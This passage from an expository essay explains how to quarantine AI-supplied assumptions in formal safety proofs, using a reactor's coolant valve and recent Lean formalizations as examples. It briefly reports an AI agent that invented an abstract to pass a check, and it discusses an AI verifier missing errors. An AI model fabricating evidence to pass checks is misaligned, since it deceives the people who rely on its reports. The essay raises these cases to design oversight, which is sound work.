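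The assessor can limit these risks by keeping some of the 60 checks out of the second AI's control. People could check the twenty assumptions that the proof uses, whether or not the second AI flags them. Another twenty checks could go to assumptions that it flagged, and the last twenty to a random selection of those it passed. If people find errors in the random selection, the assessor will know that the second AI is missing errors and can stop relying on its approval.

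## Quarantining assumptions that have not been validated

Engineers may need the reactor model before anyone has timed the coolant valve. Quarantine lets them keep using M1 but stops anyone from treating its consequences as established. They can write M1 into the theorem as a condition, label it and carry the label to every conclusion that depends on it, prove safety again from a weaker assumption, or check the valve while the plant is running.

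### M1 as a condition

The simplest method is to make M1 a hypothesis, so that the theorem becomes "if the valve opens within 3 seconds, the temperature stays below 95 °C". Let $\Gamma$ stand for D1, L1 and H1, let $S$ be the safety claim, and read $\vdash$ as "is enough to prove". In standard logic,

$$\Gamma, M1 \vdash S \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Gamma \vdash (M1 \Rightarrow S).$$

Engineers who already have a proof that uses M1 as an axiom can therefore turn it into a proof of a conditional theorem without new ideas. The conditional theorem remains true even if M1 is false. Under the quarantine, engineers can't conclude that the reactor is safe until someone establishes M1 separately.

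A theorem is useless if nothing can satisfy its conditions, just as it is if its axioms contradict each other. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, describes a project in which some results depend on a condition that nobody has shown to be satisfiable. The project labels these results as conditional, but a reader still can't tell whether they apply to anything.

### Theorems assumed first and proved later

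Mathematicians often start with a conditional theorem and later discharge its hypotheses, which means proving them so that the theorem no longer needs them.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe a proof too large for a single session of their proof assistant, HOL Light. The theorem they proved in one session assumes that nearly a thousand inequalities hold and that a computer-generated list of graphs is complete. They proved the inequalities separately, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time, and proved the list complete in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Neither program combines these results, so a reader has to confirm that the statement proved in Isabelle is the one assumed in HOL Light.

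Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. According to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the project's first phase may assume any theorem published by 31 December 1989 without proving it. By 2029 the project should have a complete proof that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from what mathematicians knew in the 1980s.

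Anthropic's AI, Claude, completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ahead of Buzzard's project. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he compiled and checked the full proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof took about eleven days and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. It follows a different route from Buzzard's and proves several deep theorems only in the special cases it needs. One of these is Mazur's theorem about elliptic curves, which Buzzard's project assumes in general form, so that assumption still needs a formal proof.

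A case from earlier in 2026 shows how quickly such assumptions can now disappear. Buzzard describes it in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in a thread of the same name. On 20 May, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used a theorem from the 1960s whose proof takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory, a branch of number theory. Buzzard writes that in 2025, formalizing that theory "seemed like a fantasy".

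Six days later, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its AI had formalized the disproof. He found that it had proved a conditional theorem: if the 1960s result holds, so does the counterexample. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reports that the AI started with around 30 assumed results and reduced them to two textbook theorems. The proof had 33,087 lines.

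On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. An OpenAI model, Sol, produced it, writing 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. The code is public, in plby's *Erdos90* repository. Buzzard ran it and confirmed that it proved difficult theorems of global class field theory. Sol's proof was a separate project, so it did not formally discharge Logical Intelligence's two hypotheses. But within about a month of the conditional proof, nobody needed to assume any of this mathematics to accept the counterexample.

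Even a well-known theorem can cause trouble if someone misstates it in Lean. Buzzard found errors in the Lean statements of the theorems assumed in the first version of Logical Intelligence's proof, and the AI corrected them in the second. Lean can't detect such errors because it doesn't check assumptions against textbooks. The Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because it allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be zero. Someone trying to prove that version would fail and probably find the mistake, whereas someone who assumed it could use it to prove anything. Assumed statements therefore need more careful reading than proved ones.

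### Why nobody can discharge M1

M1 has the same logical role as an assumed theorem, but computation cannot prove it, because the speed of a particular valve depends on its spring, air supply and state of repair. Engineers could derive M1 from a model of these factors, but that would replace one empirical assumption with several about the spring, the air and the wear. This can still help if the new assumptions are easier to check.

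Engineers can test M1. Suppose a technician times the valve 50 times and the slowest opening takes 2.7 seconds. By the same calculation used for checking a sample of an AI's assumptions, these tests rule out a failure rate above about 5.8% with 95% confidence, provided each opening is independent of the others. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take 2,995 openings without a failure. Even then, the valve might stick next winter, because the tests only cover its condition at the time.

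A proof removes a hypothesis permanently, but a test only justifies relying on M1 for a particular valve, under particular conditions, for a limited time. It must therefore be possible to return an assumption to quarantine after releasing it.

### Labels that conclusions inherit

Conditional theorems are risky in practice because people drop the "if". A safety report may summarize the jacket-cooling theorem as "the temperature stays below 95 °C", and a manager who reads only the report won't see the condition. Software can partly protect against this by passing a label from each assumption to the conclusions that depend on it.

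The idea comes from computer security. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba assigned integrity levels to programs and data so that unreliable data could not corrupt reliable data unnoticed. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data from a level below its own or write to a level above it. A high-integrity verifier could never read M1, so engineers couldn't explore the jacket-cooling proof. Biba also described a "low-water-mark" policy, which lets a program read low-level data but then lowers the program to the same level. The verifier could then use M1, but everything it produced later would also be low-level, even proofs unrelated to the valve.

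Later systems avoid this by labelling individual values. In Jif, a version of the programming language Java that Andrew Myers and colleagues developed, each value has its own label, and the compiler works out the label of every result. For the reactor, let $\lambda$ be 1 for a released assumption and 0 for a quarantined one. A proof is only as good as its weakest assumption, but a conclusion needs only one good proof, so

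$$\lambda(S) = \max\big(\min(\lambda_{D1}, \lambda_{L1}, \lambda_{H1}, \lambda_{M1}),\ \min(\lambda_{L1}, \lambda_{H1}, \lambda_{M2})\big).$$

This is the reactor's polynomial with "minimum" in place of multiplication and "maximum" in place of addition. If engineers have validated D1, L1 and H1 but neither M1 nor M2, the result is 0. Releasing either M1 or M2 raises it to 1. The label doesn't depend on the AI that found the proof, because Lean's kernel checks every step.

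Raising a label requires a deliberate act, which security researchers call endorsement. In Jif, a programmer has to write the endorsement explicitly, and the code needs the authority of whoever is vouching for the value. An endorsement of M1 would similarly name the person responsible and the evidence, while the provenance record would still list the origin class as AI generation. The AI must not be able to influence the decision, for example by writing the test report, because it could fabricate evidence, as DisMech's agent did when it invented an abstract to pass a check.

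A guess can also affect a proof that contains no low-integrity numbers. Suppose the plant has validated heat-release laws for two catalysts, and the AI picks one by guessing which catalyst is in use. Both laws have high-integrity labels, which don't record the guess. Jif handles the equivalent problem in programs by lowering the label of anything a program sets after a choice based on low-integrity data. A formal world model would need to record the choice of catalyst as an assumption with its own label.

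### Proving safety from a weaker assumption

Sometimes engineers can avoid relying on the AI's number by assuming less. Suppose the vessel is at 78 °C when the coolant valve receives its signal, and L1 and H1 together limit the heating to 2 °C per second until coolant flows. Once it flows, the jacket removes heat faster than the reaction produces it. If the valve takes $t$ seconds to open, the temperature never exceeds $78 + 2t$ °C.

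| Assumption about the valve | Upper bound on temperature | Does the proof work? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens within 3 seconds (M1) | 84 °C | Yes |
| Opens within 8 seconds | 94 °C | Yes |
| Opens within 10 seconds | 98 °C | No |
| Opens at any time, or never | None | No |

The proof requires the valve to open in less than 8.5 seconds, so M1 is far stricter than necessary. If engineers replace it with "within 8 seconds", the technician's slowest opening of 2.7 seconds leaves a margin of 5.3 seconds instead of 0.3. The weaker assumption is much easier to support with evidence, and it would still hold after some wear in the valve. The proof's failure at 10 seconds does not mean the reactor would overheat, because 98 °C is only an upper bound and a more detailed model might give a lower one.

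This is conservative overapproximation, in which the model allows everything the real valve might do, and usually more. Engineers have to check that the new assumption is weaker. "The valve takes exactly 10 seconds" excludes a valve that opens in two, even though it sounds more cautious than M1. Opening early is harmless in this simplified model, but in some real reactors, cooling too soon slows the reaction and lets unreacted chemicals build up, and these can later release their heat all at once. The verifier should therefore consider every opening time up to the limit.

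Engineers can also use a weaker version of the doubtful assumption and prove a weaker result. If they assume only that the opening time is at most 10 seconds, they can still prove that the temperature never exceeds 98 °C, which may be enough if the vessel can withstand 120 °C. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* gives a formalized example of this trade-off in mathematics. Levent Alpöge's one-page argument refutes the conjecture by a smaller margin than OpenAI's argument does, but it relies only on elementary results, and its Lean proof uses only the three standard axioms.

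Assume-guarantee reasoning applies the same idea to systems built from parts. Each part comes with a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. The valve's manufacturer might guarantee opening within 3 seconds if the air pressure is at least 5 bar. The reactor model guarantees a safe temperature if the valve opens within 8 seconds. The two fit together because 3 is less than 8:

$$(\text{pressure} \ge 5 \Rightarrow t \le 3) \ \wedge\ (t \le 8 \Rightarrow T < 95) \ \text{ gives } \ (\text{pressure} \ge 5 \Rightarrow T < 95).$$

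If the plant later buys a valve with a 5-second guarantee at the same pressure, nobody has to prove the reactor's part again. Circular guarantees need more care. If the valve works only while the reactor is below 95 °C, and the reactor stays below 95 °C only while the valve works, neither guarantee has independent support. One standard solution is to prove that each guarantee holds one moment longer than the assumption behind it, and then reason forward in time from a safe starting state.

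### Monitoring the valve during operation

The plant can also check M1 each time the control system signals the valve to open. A timer starts with the signal, and if coolant isn't flowing after 3 seconds, the system triggers the emergency quench. Lui Sha described a general form of this in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a complex one brings the system near the edge of the safe region.

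If the monitor waits $d$ seconds and the quench also takes $f$ seconds to work, the temperature can reach $78 + 2(d+f)$, so $d + f$ must be less than 8.5 seconds. With a 3-second wait, the quench must take effect in less than 5.5 seconds.

Monitoring replaces M1 with the assumptions that the sensor works and that it measures the right thing. A switch on the valve can read "open" while a blockage stops the coolant, so a flow meter would be better. The fallback also has assumptions, because the quench depends on M2. M2 is easy to monitor in advance. With a thermometer in the tank, operators can avoid starting a batch when the water is above 25 °C, whereas they can detect a slow valve only after the reactor has begun to heat up.

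Ammann wants monitoring to compare incoming observations with the whole mathematical model, as an extra layer of defence. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) presents a method for deriving the monitor's conditions from a verified model. While those conditions hold, the model's safety proof applies to the real system. Such a monitor can also detect effects that the AI left out. For example, if the chemicals start to decompose above 90 °C, the temperature will rise faster than the model allows, even though nobody wrote an assumption about decomposition that could be labelled. But the alarm could come too late, because at 2 °C per second the temperature rises from 90 to 95 °C in 2.5 seconds, and decomposition would make it rise faster.

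Rare joint failures are even harder to rule out by observation. If a shared power supply made the pump and the valve fail together once in a thousand uses on average, the plant would still have a 37% chance of seeing no joint failure in 1,000 uses. A clean record would therefore do little to support M3, and the first evidence against it could be the accident itself. Engineers would learn more from tracing the wiring than from watching for failures.

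### Releasing and withdrawing an assumption

We found no published rules for releasing assumptions from quarantine in a formal world model. The cases from mathematics suggest that the rules should first require a check of the assumption's exact statement, because Logical Intelligence's AI initially assumed the wrong versions of real theorems. A test showing that the valve usually opens within 3 seconds would not be enough to release the assumption that it always does. Before anyone sees the results, the team should also decide how many tests to run and what would count as failure.

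| Assumption | Evidence that could justify release | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| M1: valve opens within 3 seconds | Timed openings of the installed valve at operating pressure | After repair or replacement, a slow opening, or a set period |
| M2: quench water never above 25 °C | Tank temperatures through a hot summer, with an alarm afterwards | After a higher reading or a change to the tank |
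| M3: independent failures | A search for shared power, air and maintenance, with failure records | After a change to any of these |

An engineer's approval, a second AI's agreement or a paper that merely assumed the same number would not validate M1, because none of them tests it. The completed safety proof would not validate M1 either, because it assumes M1.

The technician who times the valve should sign the measurements, and someone else should decide whether they justify releasing the assumption from quarantine. For a minor design study, that could be another engineer on the team. For operating the plant, it should be the assessor or someone the assessor appoints, with no stake in the production schedule. Whoever decides should state where the release applies, so that a team with a different valve can't rely on it.

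Suppose the maintenance crew later fits a slower valve and the assessor withdraws M1. The conditional theorem is still correct, so the verifier doesn't have to check its proof again. Software only has to recalculate the labels. If M2 is still released, the quench proof keeps the safety conclusion at 1. If not, the conclusion and everything that depends on it return to quarantine.

Some consequences lie outside the proofs. Operators may have raised a production limit because the reactor model was released, or another team may have copied the 3-second value. An engineer may have released a second assumption based on a calculation that used M1. The release records should link to all of these so that someone can review them. Ammann's planned database would check additions incrementally instead of rechecking everything, and withdrawals would need similar links in the opposite direction.

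The reason for the withdrawal also affects which other assumptions need checking. A new valve affects only M1. But if the original valve was always slower than assumed because the AI gave a typical value instead of a maximum, the AI may have made the same mistake in its other guesses. M2 can stay released if it has its own measurements, but any unvalidated assumptions from the same session should be audited sooner.

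### Whether anything would still count as proved

Strict quarantine could leave engineers with almost nothing they can rely on. If a tenth of a model's assumptions are quarantined and a proof uses 20 assumptions chosen at random, the chance that none of the 20 is quarantined is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If half are quarantined, the chance is about one in a million. Strict quarantine already rules out both of the reactor's temperature proofs, since one uses M1 and the other uses M2.

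Engineers can look for proofs that avoid the quarantined assumptions. Logical Intelligence reduced its assumed results from about 30 to two, which suggests that a first proof may assume much more than it needs. But engineers often can't replace an assumption with a proof, as mathematicians can. For this reactor, the earlier case of a stuck valve and hot quench water shows that no proof can work from the other assumptions alone.

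Another option is to let the required evidence depend on the use. Engineers can compare designs or plan tests with M1 in quarantine, because a wrong result would waste some of their time. They could also run the plant with water in place of the reacting chemicals. Full production would need a released proof. Someone has to enforce these boundaries, though, since a result from a design study can easily end up in a safety report.

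Limiting how people use the reactor can also make a new proof possible. Suppose the operators load so little of the chemicals that a complete reaction could raise the temperature by at most 15 °C, even with no cooling. A vessel starting at 78 °C would then never exceed 93 °C, whether or not the valve opened and however warm the quench water was. This proof needs evidence about the total heat of the reaction and a batch-size limit that the plant can enforce. It doesn't use M1 or M2, so the plant could make small batches while the technician tests the valve.

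The objection is therefore strong against a rule that bans all use of quarantined assumptions, but much weaker against one that restricts what people may do with the results. A more serious danger is that a team with hundreds of assumptions in quarantine will release them in bulk to meet a deadline. The support sets can reduce that pressure, because a conclusion needs only one proof that is free of quarantined assumptions. The team can count the quarantined assumptions in each support set and start with the set that has the fewest. M3, which neither reactor proof uses, can stay in quarantine indefinitely.
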